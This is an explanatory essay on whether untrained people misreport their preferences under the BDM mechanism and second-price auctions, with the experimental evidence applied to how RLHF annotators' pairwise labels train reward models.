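# Whether untrained human annotators under-report their true preferences

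## Preferences, prices and pairwise labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators, also called labellers, compare an AI chatbot's responses to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use those marks to train a separate reward model, which can score any response. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

Developers fit the reward model to the preferences annotators report, so if these differ systematically from their true preferences, training pulls the chatbot towards the reports. Experimental economists have found a similar problem. Even when they pay people under rules that make honesty about how much they value something the best strategy, many people with no training in those rules misstate their values. It is harder to tell whether untrained annotators also misreport their preferences, and whether they under-report them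 in particular, because annotators usually just choose between two responses, whereas the economists' subjects name an amount of money.

### Getting an honest price

Economists measure how much someone values a good by what she would exchange for it. A buyer's willingness to pay (WTP) is the most she would give for the good, and an owner's willingness to accept (WTA) is the least he would take to part with it. If they expect their answers to influence the price, a buyer has a reason to understate her WTP when asked, and an owner has a reason to overstate his WTA. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* describes a similar problem for a public agency that tries to work out the right market price from traders' reports. Traders have a reason to understate how much they want to buy or sell, because doing so may move the price in their favor.

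The solution is to make the price a person pays independent of what she says. Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if the respondent's best strategy is to report truthfully. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published one such rule, now called the BDM mechanism after them, in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964).

A buyer states the most she would pay for an item, such as a mug. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the mug at that price. Otherwise, she doesn't buy it. Her figure affects whether she buys the mug but not the price she pays.

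Suppose the mug is worth $10 to her and she bids $6, hoping for a bargain. If the price is $6 or less, she buys the mug and pays the same as she would have with an honest bid of $10. If the price is above $10, she goes without it under either bid. The low bid makes a difference only when the price falls between $6 and $10. At $8, for example, she misses out on a gain of $2. A bid of $12 makes a difference only when the price falls between $10 and $12. At $11, she has to pay $1 more than the mug is worth to her. So neither bid ever leaves her better off than a bid of $10 would.

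A little algebra gives the average cost of a mistake. Let the mug be worth v, let the buyer bid b, and let every price between zero and some maximum M be equally likely. For bids within that range, her expected gain is

(vb − b²/2) / M,

which is greatest when b = v and falls short of that maximum by (b − v)² / 2M for any other bid. With prices running up to $20, the honest bid of $10 earns $2.50 on average, the bid of $6 earns $2.10 and the bid of $12 earns $2.40. A different spread of prices would change these sums but not the best bid, provided that the bid cannot influence the draw. Nor does the buyer need to estimate any probabilities, since honesty does at least as well as any alternative at every single price.

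The rule is reversed for an owner. He states the least he would accept, the experimenter draws an offer, and he sells at that offer if it is no lower than his figure. Suppose his mug is worth $10 to him. If he asks $13 and the offer is $12, he keeps the mug and misses a $2 gain. If he asks $7 and the offer is $8, he sells and is $2 worse off. A bargainer's instinct would be to state too low a figure as a buyer and too high a figure as an owner, so only buyers would be tempted to under-report.

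Experimenters sometimes run BDM as a list of choices. The buyer says whether she would buy at each price on the list, and the experimenter then draws one line at random and carries out her choice. Her value lies where her answers switch from yes to no. In this form, a BDM value comes from a series of two-way choices, each involving a price, which is about as close as BDM comes to an annotator's task.

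The argument for honesty depends on the buyer knowing what the mug is worth to her. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, drop that assumption. Their running example is a consumer who has to value an AI product before its launch and can learn what it would be worth to her only through time and effort. The BDM mechanism may give her too little reason to make that effort. A planner who relies on the resulting bids can then estimate consumers' eventual valuations less accurately than if he had skipped the experiment and used only the beliefs they already shared. The consumer may truthfully report her present valuation and still miss the one she would have reached after looking into the product. The same could presumably be true of an annotator who skims two long answers.

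### The second-price auction

Vickrey's own rule sets the price using rival bids instead of a random draw. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Again, a bidder's own bid determines whether she buys but does not affect the price she pays.

*Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Brown University, proves in a few lines that bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the others do. Let v be the value of the object to a bidder and p the highest bid among her rivals. If she wins, she gains v − p, whatever she bid, and if she loses, she gains nothing. She therefore wants to win when v is above p and lose when v is below p, and a bid of v does both. Vickrey added the condition that bidders do not collude. He also saw a practical benefit, which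 is that bidders no longer need to guess what their rivals will offer and can concentrate on what the object is worth to them.

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, by contrast, the winner pays her own bid, so an honest bid guarantees a gain of zero and a sensible bidder goes lower. Vickrey worked out how much lower for a simple case in which N bidders draw their values independently and uniformly from a range that starts at zero, and each cares only about expected gain. In equilibrium, each bids (N − 1)/N of her value, which is half of it against one rival and 80% against four. He also found that under a third-price rule the best bid is somewhat above one's value. A low bid may therefore be a misreport or good tactics, depending on the payment rule.

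### Values that the experimenter already knows

Neither BDM nor the second-price auction lets an experimenter check whether a particular bid is honest. If a woman bids $6 for a mug, it may be worth $6 to her, or it may be worth $10 and she has underbid by $4. Economists get around this by using an induced value, which the experimenter sets. For example, they offer a card for sale and promise to redeem it for $2. The card is worth $2 to whoever holds it, so a bid of $1.50 is 50 cents too low, and taste can't explain the gap.

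Economists can identify misreporting in induced-value experiments because they assign each participant a value, for example by giving her a card marked "$2". She does not have to work out how much she likes something, as she would in an ordinary choice. Induced values therefore test whether people understand and apply the rule. They cannot test whether people know what a mug is worth to them, let alone how good they find a paragraph of advice.

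### From a comparison to a reward model

Pairwise labelling starts with a prompt, either from a user or written for the purpose. A model generates two responses to it. An annotator, who has written instructions, reads both and marks the one she judges better. That mark is a pairwise preference label. The developers collect many labels, fit the reward model to them, and then use its scores to train the chatbot.

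*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the process, which OpenAI used to produce the InstructGPT models. The team used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who ranked several outputs for each prompt. Each ranking amounts to a set of pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the team used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model's scores replace the annotators' judgments at this stage, so any systematic error in the annotators' reports can spread to requests that none of them judged.

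Ouyang and colleagues claim only that this procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick are blunter in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), where they treat a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values.

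Annotators can often report more than which response they prefer. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models. It ran from "A much better" to "B much better" with no midpoint, so an indifferent annotator still had to choose a side. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena let users choose a tie. According to Lambert, almost all developers reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before they train on it, whatever the scale. The resulting labels don't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one.

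To turn these labels into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Write rA and rB for the rewards of responses A and B. The model assumes that an annotator picks A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

When the rewards are equal, the probability of choosing response A is 50%. A lead of 1 for A makes it 73%, and a lead of 3 makes it 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting the scores to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log P(chosen over rejected) across the data. If A leads by 1, a label for A adds 0.31 to that sum and a label for B adds 1.31, so a surprising label adds more than an expected one.

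The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The size of a difference comes from how reliably annotators choose one response over the other, so they don't have to say how strongly they prefer it.

### Level, order and strength

A person's report of a preference can be wrong about its level (how much she values one thing), its order (which of two things she prefers) or its strength (how much more she values the one she prefers).

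Suppose a blue mug is worth $10 to someone and a white mug is worth $7. If she bids $3 less than each mug is worth to her, both bids are too low, but their order and the $3 gap are still correct. If she bids half of each value, the gap shrinks to $1.50, but the blue mug still ranks first. Her bids reverse the order only if she lowers the blue bid by over $3 more than the white one, for instance by bidding $6 for the blue mug and the full $7 for the white one. If she were asked to pick a mug instead, she would presumably pick the blue one in either of the first two cases.

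Even strong evidence that people bid below their true values in auctions does not show that pairwise labels are wrong. Low bidding would reverse the order of two options only if people lowered their bids for the better one so much more that it fell below the other. An annotator can under-report the strength of her preference by marking "slightly better" when she finds a response far better, or by calling a tie. If she picks the response she likes less, she has reported the wrong order, which the term "under-reporting" describes poorly.

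Pairwise labels are also worst at conveying the strength of a preference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare an edit that removes an obvious spelling mistake with one that replaces dangerous medical advice with sound advice. Nearly every annotator would choose the improved version in both cases. On the Bradley–Terry reading, equal choice frequencies mean equal improvements, which is plainly wrong here. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any given pair, so there is no frequency to observe. This second objection seems weaker, since a reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs. Pooling doesn't address the first objection, though, because even a perfectly measured frequency would show only how reliably people agree on an improvement, and they can agree completely on a trivial one.

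Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only the order in which responses are ranked can guarantee selecting the model the developer most prefers. In their proof, two chatbots differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels would be identical, so any such method would choose the same chatbot for both, and one developer would get the chatbot they like less. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training chooses badly.

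Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five labellers did this for over 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. But nobody paid anything, as Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge. Because no price was drawn and no trade took place, an annotator who inflated her figure lost nothing, so the argument for honesty under the BDM mechanism does not apply.

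The table sets out what each method can reveal about a person who answers truthfully.

| Method | Level | Order | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDM mechanism or second-price auction | Yes, in money | Yes, from two bids | Yes, as the gap between two bids |
| Single pairwise label | No | Yes | No |
| Graded comparison | No | Yes | Roughly, in steps of no fixed size |
| Many labels fitted with Bradley–Terry | No | Yes | Only if choice frequency tracks strength |
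| Stated WTP for the better response | No | Yes | Yes, in money that nobody pays |

Annotators can report a preference truthfully only if they have one, and some researchers doubt that they always have one before someone asks them to choose between two responses.

### What counts as untrained

People described as "untrained" may have received quite different preparation before they report their preferences. In the strict sense, an untrained person has been told only the rules. For example, she knows that the experimenter will draw a price and that she buys if it is no higher than her bid. An experimenter may also give her worked examples, like the $6 and $12 bids for the mug, let her practise before any money is at stake, show her what her bid earned or cost her, or advise her that bidding her true value is the best she can do. Each of these is a form of training, and a group that one experimenter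 calls untrained may have had two or three of them.

Annotators are hard to place on this scale. Ouyang and colleagues describe their labellers as trained, and OpenAI's instructions to them, which Lambert recovered after the company had deleted them, run to pages on how to rank responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. These instructions explain which qualities to look for. Auction participants learn from examples, practice and feedback what effect their answers have, but an annotator could know her guidelines by heart and still have no idea how her label changes a reward model.

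## What untrained people report when the true value is known

Several teams have used induced values to measure how much people's reports differ from their true values. The direction of the error seems to depend largely on the person's role. Sellers usually ask for more than the object is worth to them, while the few buyers who misreported in the clearest BDM test all bid too little. Bidders in second-price auctions err in both directions.

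### Sellers

In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) gave each of 245 students a card that they could redeem for $2 or sell under the BDM rule. A sticker hid the random price, and a student's best answer was $2 whatever the price was.

Only 16.7% of the students named a price within five cents of $2. With a second card, the share rose to 31.1%. Most of the wrong prices were too high, which Cason and Plott attribute largely to students who believed that sellers receive the price they name.

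Few of these students would have learned from the result that they had made a mistake. A wrong price costs a seller money only if the random price falls between it and the true value. Only 28% of the students who misreported could have earned more on their draw by stating a different price.

Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated these results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. Only 7.9% of their participants named the true value, according to Späth (2023) in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*. Späth then tested whether people's reports can still rank values correctly when the amounts are wrong.

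He recruited 150 people at a laboratory in Potsdam and gave each of them a virtual object to keep or sell. The object was worth 60 points to half of them and 30 points to the other half, with each point worth one cent. The random price could be any whole number from 0 to 100. The instructions, which were less than a page long, gave the object's value and the range of prices, and explained when a participant would sell and what she would receive. They contained no worked examples or advice.

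Of the 75 people with the 60-point object, 10 (13.3%) gave an earnings-maximising price, which Späth defined as 60 or 61. Of the 75 with the 30-point object, 4 (5.3%) gave an earnings-maximising price. Most of the others asked too much. The average price was 73 for the 60-point object and 54 for the 30-point object.

Sellers lost little money by asking the wrong price. The formula for a buyer's average loss from a wrong bid also holds for a seller's asking price. With the averages and spreads that Späth gives, the mean loss is about 2.4 cents for the more valuable object and 4.1 cents for the other, while an honest seller could expect to earn about 68 cents and 55 cents respectively. Some participants may have seen little reason to think hard about their answer. Those who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to answer correctly, by roughly 10 percentage points per extra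 minute, although people who read slowly may also be more careful in general.

Späth's participants nevertheless asked more, on average, for the object that was worth more. He concludes that researchers can use BDM to compare goods even with minimal instructions, but shouldn't trust it to give the exact value of a single good. This supports the distinction between level and order, with two qualifications.

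The true values of the two objects differed by 30 points, but the average asking prices differed by only 19 and the medians by 15. As a group, people who overstated both values therefore understated how much more the better object was worth.

No participant priced both objects, so Späth's result concerns the order of group averages and isn't direct evidence of how any one person would rank the objects. Individual prices overlapped considerably. If they roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen seller of the 60-point object would have asked for more than a randomly chosen seller of the 30-point object about four times in five. Someone who priced both might rank them correctly more often than that, because a habit of asking too much would presumably raise both prices.

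### When sellers ask too little

Sellers don't always overstate. The highest price that the experimenter might draw should not affect their answers, but *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that sellers' stated prices tend to vary with it. Studies that set this maximum far above what any real buyer would pay may therefore have produced biased estimates.

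*BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) gives average asking prices from two experiments in which sellers had an item worth $3. In an unpublished experiment by Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman, the average was $2.70 when offers went up to $4 and $3.16 when they went up to $6. In an earlier experiment by Horlick and colleagues, the averages for those two ranges were $2.68 and $3.41. A wider range, which their description implies went up to $12, raised the average to $5.45.

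Sellers of the same $3 item can under-report its value by about 30 cents or over-report it by nearly $2.50, depending on the range of possible prices, which should not affect their answer. This makes it hard to generalize about which way untrained people err. Cason and Plott's sellers asked too much, but a narrower range might have produced a different result.

Random answers could explain part of this. If some sellers are honest and the rest pick a number at random from the range of offers, the random picks average $2 when offers stop at $4, which pulls the overall average below $3. When offers go up to $12, the random picks average $6 and pull the overall average above $3.

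Random answers can't account for Späth's results, though. His more valuable object was worth 60 points in a range that went up to 100, so random answers would have averaged 50 and pulled the group's average below the true value. His sellers' answers averaged 73, so something other than a pull towards the middle of the range raised them.

Horlick and colleagues planned a follow-up for February 2026 that varies the item's value while keeping the range of offers fixed. Each of about 75 participants sells cards worth $3, $6 and $9, in random order, with offers always running from $0 to $12. They predict that people will ask too much for the $3 card, too little for the $9 card, and the right amount on average for the $6 card, which lies at the midpoint of the range. The $6 prediction looks doubtful because sellers in both earlier experiments overstated the value of a $3 item in a range up to $6,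 where it also lies at the midpoint. If the $9 prediction holds, the same sellers will over-report one value and under-report another within a few minutes.

### Buyers under the BDM mechanism

In *Testing willingness to pay elicitation mechanisms in the field*, Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues (2021) obtained far more honest reports from 200 villagers in a part of rural Uganda where literacy is low. Many researchers would have expected these villagers to struggle. Each villager could buy a voucher and immediately exchange it for 1,400 Ugandan shillings, around 30% of a day's farm wage. Possible prices ran from 0 to 2,000 shillings in steps of 200.

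About 86% of the villagers bid optimally, and the rest all under-bid, since nobody bid more than 1,400 shillings. Burchardi and colleagues counted any bid from 1,200 to 1,400 shillings as optimal, because no price lay between those two amounts and buying at exactly 1,400 brings no gain. That rule is more lenient than Späth's, but it accounts for little of the difference, since the vast majority bid exactly 1,400.

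Burchardi and colleagues also compared four versions of the procedure, with 50 people in each. In the plain version, a villager named her highest price, and 78% of villagers bid optimally. In the other three, the interviewer went through a list of prices in ascending order until the villager said no. These three versions differed in whether the villager drew the price herself and in what she heard about the chances of each price. The shares who bid optimally in them were 90%, 82% and 92%.

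The higher shares are only weak evidence that people report more truthfully when they answer a series of yes-or-no questions. The 12-point difference between the plain version and the otherwise identical list could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared once Burchardi and colleagues allowed for which interviewer each villager had met.

The interviewers made a large difference. Village and experimental version together explained only 6% of the variation in whether people bid optimally, and adding the interviewer's identity raised that to 47%. Burchardi and colleagues infer that comprehension depends strongly on the interviewer's skill. Some interviewers may instead have hinted at the right answer, and these statistics can't show whether they did.

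The participants in Cason and Plott's experiment were sellers, and most of them asked for more than $2 for a token worth $2. Burchardi and colleagues incorrectly say that many participants reported a WTP of less than $2 for the token. Anyone who relied on that description would think the best-known BDM experiment had found under-reporting.

### How much explanation people received

The Ugandan villagers were "untrained" only in a loose sense, because an interviewer explained the procedure to each of them in person. To build trust, the interviewer first gave the villager a practice voucher worth 100 shillings and exchanged it for cash on the spot. The random prices were printed on scratchcards in advance, so a bid clearly could not influence them.

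Before she bid, the villager also studied three charts, each showing an imaginary bid for a voucher worth 1,600 shillings and the profit or loss at every possible price. She had to pick the chart that gave the best chance of buying the voucher, and then the one that gave the best chance of buying it without risking a loss. The second question comes close to teaching the right strategy, because the way to buy as often as possible without a loss is to bid the voucher's value. It also raises the risk of bidding too much, which may be one reason nobody did. On their first attempt, 93% answered the second question correctly. If someone got a question wrong, the interviewer was supposed to explain again and repeat the question, up to three attempts in all.

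After bidding, the villagers answered further questions about what would happen at particular prices and could then revise their bids. Five asked to revise their bid for the voucher, but only one changed it. Whatever made their bids so accurate must have come earlier, perhaps from the explanation or the charts.

Späth's participants had a few lines of text on a screen. Instruction probably explains much of the difference between his 5 to 13% and the Ugandan 78 to 92%, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The villagers were buying, while the Potsdam participants were selling. The villagers also had more at stake relative to their incomes and gave their answers to a person sitting in front of them. Comparing the two studies cannot separate these influences.

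Comprehension questions alone don't guarantee honest bids. In Rosato and Tymula's *A novel experimental test of truthful bidding in second-price auctions* (2024), an Australian experiment, participants heard the instructions read aloud while they followed them on screen, then answered five comprehension questions. They saw the correct answer and an explanation after each one, and anyone who got a question wrong received another of the same type. Even so, when participants bid on a voucher whose value they knew, only 40% bid that value.

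### Other evidence on buyers

The Ugandan experiment provides little evidence about the size of buyers' errors under minimal instructions, because few people made any. Fewer than 30 of the 200 villagers under-bid for the voucher.

Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004), in *Revealing Consumers' Willingness-To-Pay*, compared BDM with the second-price auction. Späth lists their work among the studies that found people state significantly different values under BDM than under other incentive-compatible rules. An honest buyer would name the same figure under either rule, so a systematic difference means people misreport under at least one. The difference doesn't show which one, or whether the bids are too high or too low.

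In northern Ghana, Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2020) compared BDM with take-it-or-leave-it offers, in which the seller names a price and the customer says yes or no. Burchardi and colleagues report that WTP was higher with the take-it-or-leave-it offers. If people answer a simple yes-or-no question more truthfully, the BDM buyers were under-reporting. Cole and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison and found a smaller difference between the two methods. The experimenters didn't set the true value in either study, so we can't tell which method, if either, measured it accurately.

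The Ugandan villagers also bid for a bar of soap. The most common bid was what the villager believed the soap cost in a shop. Burchardi and colleagues treated any higher bid as a possible mistake, since the villager believed she could buy the soap for less in a shop, but acknowledged that a higher bid might make sense if it saved her a trip. They could not identify under-bidding, because a villager who bid half the shop price may have bid less than the soap was worth to her or may simply not have wanted it very much.

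### Bidders in second-price auctions

Auction experiments give more mixed results. Rosato and Tymula list four earlier experiments with induced values. Kagel and Levin (1993) found 67% of bids above the true value and 6% below it, and Cooper and Fang (2008) found 40% above and 16% below. Garratt and colleagues (2012) found the two errors almost equally common, with 38% above and 41% below. In their own 2019 experiment, Rosato and Tymula found 22% above and 38% below. Truthful bids were a minority in all four experiments, ranging from 21% to 44%.

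In a 2024 study, 78 people recruited at the University of Sydney each received 25 Australian dollars to bid with. Each participant bid against one rival for a voucher. The vouchers' values varied at random between $0 and $20, and each participant knew only her own. Thirty-one participants bid exactly what the voucher was worth, 27 bid too little, by $2.69 on average, and 20 bid too much, by $4.73 on average.

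Under-bidding was somewhat more common than over-bidding, but over-bids missed the true value by more. The errors nearly cancelled out, with an average bid of $10.54 and an average voucher value of $10.26. The averages alone would therefore not reveal that 60% of participants had misreported. On average, participants bid about 95 cents more for each extra dollar a voucher was worth, so they compressed differences in value far less than Späth's sellers did.

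The limits on bidding may partly explain why over-bids were larger than under-bids. Participants could bid from $0 to $25, so someone with a $10 voucher could under-bid by at most $10 but over-bid by up to $15. A few extreme bids also contributed to the difference, but after Rosato and Tymula removed the three people who had missed the value by more than $11, over-bids were still larger, at $3.87 compared with $1.83 for under-bids.

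A person's errors had no significant link to either her score on the comprehension questions or her feeling short of cash. This suggests that people can answer questions about an auction's rules correctly and still not act on those rules. However, a sample of 78 could easily miss a modest effect.

### Bidding for a real object

The same 78 people also bid for a travel mug. This task was closer to ordinary preferences because nobody had told them what the mug was worth to them. To detect misreporting, Rosato and Tymula gave each person a series of simple choices after the auction and compared her bid with the value those choices implied.

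Suppose a woman bids $10 and her rival bids $6. She would win the mug and pay $6. If the mug is worth $10 to her, she should be equally happy to buy it for $6 or receive $4 in cash. Rosato and Tymula therefore offered each participant a choice between buying the mug at a fixed price and receiving a sum of money, and varied the sum around the amount the participant's bid implied. If the woman turns down $5 to buy the mug at $6, it must be worth at least $11 to her, and her bid of $10 was too low. If she takes $3 instead of the mug, it is worth no more than $9 to her, and she bid too much.

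The researchers did not tell participants how they had chosen the price, since someone who knew might have changed her bid to get a better offer later. They also excluded nine people who switched back and forth between the mug and the money. Of the remaining 69 people, 35 had bid too little for the mug and 25 too much. Only nine had bid within 25 cents of the value implied by their choices.

The average under-bid was $2.21 and the average over-bid was $2.34, a difference too small to be strong evidence. In addition, 32 people chose the mug every time or the money every time, so their choices showed only the direction of their error. Rosato and Tymula assigned each of them an error of $3, which probably understates some of their errors. Among the 37 people whose choices revealed a value, under-bids were slightly larger than over-bids, at $1.47 against $1.35. Over-bids were therefore larger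 than under-bids for the voucher, but not clearly for the mug.

All of this assumes that the choices reveal what the mug is worth to people. Rosato and Tymula prefer that reading because someone choosing between a mug and a sum of money needn't think about a rival or an unknown price. They accept that the bids could instead be honest and the choices distorted. For instance, a participant might have become attached to the mug by the time she made her choices. In that case the experiment would be evidence that two-way choices, which annotators also make, can distort what people report.

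In another auction study, Kassas and colleagues (2018) had people bid for eight vegetable products and then let the losing bidders buy at a random price. A significant share had over-bid rather than under-bid. Rosato and Tymula point out that this test misses many errors in both directions. Someone who values a product at $4, bids $3 and later agrees to buy it for $2 would count as consistent, even though she under-bid by $1.

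The voucher errors did not predict the mug errors. Of the 16 people who over-bid for the voucher and remained in the mug analysis, seven over-bid for the mug and seven under-bid. Of the 31 who bid honestly for the voucher, only four did so for the mug. These results give little support for using an induced-value test to screen for annotators who report all their preferences accurately.

### How far the role explains the direction

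An instinct to bargain could explain the errors of Cason and Plott's sellers and the Ugandan buyers, but not those of the many bidders who offered more than a voucher was worth or the sellers who asked $2.70 for a $3 item when offers went up to $4.

The evidence is also weaker for buyers than for sellers. Several experiments have found that sellers ask too much, while the evidence on the direction of buyers' errors under BDM comes mostly from the few villagers who under-bid after a procedure that warned them against over-bidding. Späth tested only sellers, and Burchardi and colleagues tested only buyers. A fair test would assign people to the two roles at random and give them the same instructions, stakes and range of prices.

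Annotators are neither buyers nor sellers, so the experiments don't imply that annotators under-report. They do give good reason to doubt that people report accurately just because it is in their interest.

| Study | Role and rule | Instruction | Share truthful | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and Plott | Seller, BDM | Brief, no training | 16.7%, then 31.1% on a second card | Mostly too high |
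| Späth, object worth 60 | Seller, BDM | Brief text, no examples | 13.3% | Mostly too high |
| Späth, object worth 30 | Seller, BDM | Brief text, no examples | 5.3% | Mostly too high |
| Burchardi and colleagues, voucher | Buyer, BDM and price lists | Explained in person, with practice voucher and checks | 86% (78% in plain BDM) | Always too low |
| Rosato and Tymula, voucher | Bidder, second-price auction | Read aloud, with comprehension questions | 40% | Too low slightly more often, but larger when too high |
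| Rosato and Tymula, mug | Bidder, second-price auction | Read aloud, with comprehension questions | 13%, judged by later choices | Too low more often, similar in size |

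## Why people misreport when honesty pays

People may misreport because they misunderstand the rule, because mistakes cost them very little, because the range of possible prices sways them, or because they don't know what the good is worth to them. These explanations predict different errors, so experiments can partly tell them apart.

### The first-price misconception

A game form misconception is a mistaken belief about how one's report determines the outcome. Cason and Plott attributed most of their sellers' errors to the mistaken belief that sellers receive the price they name, as in a first-price sale.

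A seller who believes this has a reason to ask for more than the card is worth. If she asks $2 for a $2 card, she expects no profit. A higher price would bring a profit but make a sale less likely.

Her best price under this belief is easy to work out. Let the card be worth v, let offers be equally likely anywhere between zero and m, and let her ask b. With probability b/m the offer falls short and she keeps the card. Otherwise she sells, and she thinks she will receive b. She therefore believes that her expected earnings are

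(vb + b(m − b)) / m.

This is greatest when v + m − 2b = 0, so she asks (v + m)/2. For a $2 card, she asks 1 + m/2, or $4 when offers go up to $6.

The same model also applies to buyers, though Cason and Plott's experiment had none. A buyer who thinks she will pay her own bid expects to gain v − b with probability b/m, or (v − b)b/m on average. This is greatest when b = v/2, so she bids $5 for a mug worth $10 to her. The same mistake about the rule would therefore make sellers over-report and buyers under-report, even if both meant to be equally honest.

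In the Ugandan experiment, a villager with this misconception would have bid about 700 shillings for the 1,400-shilling voucher. The under-bidding is only weak evidence that villagers held it, because the charts warning them against losses could also have lowered their bids.

The misconception could also make owners appear to value things more than buyers do, a pattern economists call the endowment effect. But *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* argues that the effect has other causes.

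The misconception fits Späth's average prices, but it can't account for all the misreporting. With offers from 0 to 100 points, sellers who held it would have asked 80 points for the 60-point object and 65 for the 30-point object. If two-thirds of the sellers had asked those prices and the rest had been honest, the averages would have been close to the 73 and 54 he found. But only 13% and 5% named an honest price, so many of the remaining third would have been making some other mistake.

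A seller with this belief also never asks for less than the card's value, v, because (v + m)/2 is above v whenever offers can exceed v. So the misconception can't explain why sellers of a $3 card asked only $2.70 on average when offers went up to $4.

### How common the misconception is

To estimate how many people hold the misconception, researchers have to allow for ordinary carelessness. Cason and Plott used a model in which people can name any price but are more likely to name one that they expect to earn more from. The probability of naming a price b is proportional to

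exp(λE(b)),

where E(b) is the expected earnings from that price and λ measures how sensitive people are to earnings. If λ is zero, every price is equally likely. As λ grows, people settle on the best price. Researchers can then suppose that a share of the answers follows the true earnings and the rest follows the earnings that someone with the misconception would expect, and estimate the two shares from the data.

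Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, studied 2,575 members of an online panel. Each participant sold a $1 card and a $3 card under three ranges of offers, giving six prices per person. They estimated that just 3.8% of the answers came from the first-price misconception.

However, their participants were about as inaccurate as Cason and Plott's. Only 15.5% of the asking prices matched the card's value exactly, and 31% came within 10% of it. The participants had read several worked examples and had to correct any wrong answers to the comprehension questions before continuing. This preparation may have removed the misconception but not other sources of error. The two studies may also differ because any such estimate depends on how the model treats careless answers.

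A second experiment in the same paper used a second-price auction for sellers. Four people each named a price for their card, and whoever named the lowest price sold their card at the second-lowest price. The 428 people in groups without computer bidders asked for an average of 16 cents less than their cards were worth. If they had expected to receive their own price, they would have asked for more than the cards were worth.

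Bull and colleagues tested whether people mistake the BDM mechanism for a task in which they trade at the price they name. They compared BDM with a task that does work that way, because anyone who confuses the two should behave the same way in both. The misconception that accounted for people's answers under BDM could not also account for their choices in the closely related tasks. Bull and colleagues concluded that, at a minimum, people must also hold other misconceptions.

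Given this, some people may still hold the first-price misconception, but it can't explain most of the errors. Other misconceptions could explain the rest. But almost any wrong answer fits some misconception, so the general idea that misconceptions cause the errors is testable only when someone specifies the misconception in advance, as Cason and Plott did.

### Mistakes that cost very little

People might understand the rule and still put little effort into their answers, because errors cost little under the BDM mechanism. Suppose a seller asks $3 for a card she values at $2, and all offers from zero to $4 are equally likely. She loses money only if the offer falls between $2 and $3, which happens a quarter of the time. Those offers average $2.50, so she loses an average of 50 cents in those cases, and her expected loss overall is 12.5 cents.

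An honest seller in this example would expect to earn $2.50, and asking 50% too much would lower that by 5%. Smaller errors cost almost nothing because the expected loss, (b − v)² / 2m, grows with the square of the error. Asking $2.20 instead of $2 costs half a cent.

Drichoutis and colleagues trace this objection to Harrison, who argued in 1989 that participants in first-price auction experiments gave up very little money even when their bids looked far from the theoretical prediction. If he is right, a wrong price may be better evidence of how little was at stake than of how people think.

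The low cost of errors can't by itself explain why people misreport in one direction rather than the other, though. A seller who asks $1 for the $2 card has the same expected loss as one who asks $3. Carelessness could still push the average report above or below the true value if the range leaves more room for error on one side than on the other.

### Paying more, less or nothing

If people misreport because errors cost them little money, they should misreport less when errors cost more. Drichoutis and colleagues tested this by varying the chance that participants' decisions would earn them any money. Some participants knew they would receive their earnings, others had a 50%, 1% or 0.2% chance, and the last group knew the amounts were hypothetical. The researchers also varied whether one or all of the six decisions counted.

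Changing the chance of payment had no detectable effect on accuracy. The average error, as a share of the card's value, was 51% when payment was certain, 53% at a 50% chance, 51% at 1%, 50% at 0.2% and 55% when the amounts were hypothetical. An expected loss of 12.5 cents under certain payment falls to 0.025 cents at a 0.2% chance, yet people were no less accurate. Payment made no detectable difference in the second-price auction either.

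The experiment could have missed a small effect, because each of its 25 groups had only about 100 participants and the standard error of the difference between two groups was around six percentage points. The more serious limitation is that even the best-paid participants had little to lose, since no card was worth more than $3. The experiment shows that tiny payments work no better than none, but not how people would price a card worth $300.

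Drichoutis and colleagues report that people were more accurate with the $3 card than with the $1 card, and take this as evidence that larger rewards improve accuracy. But they measure error as a percentage of the card's value, and much of the improvement comes from dividing by $3 instead of $1. When offers went up to $4, the average error in the group that was certain to be paid for one randomly chosen decision was about 62% of the $1 card's value (62 cents) and 19% of the $3 card's (56 cents). The gap was wider when offers went up to $6, at about $1.02 and 68 cents, but that range also leaves far more room to ask too much for a $1 card than for a $3 card.

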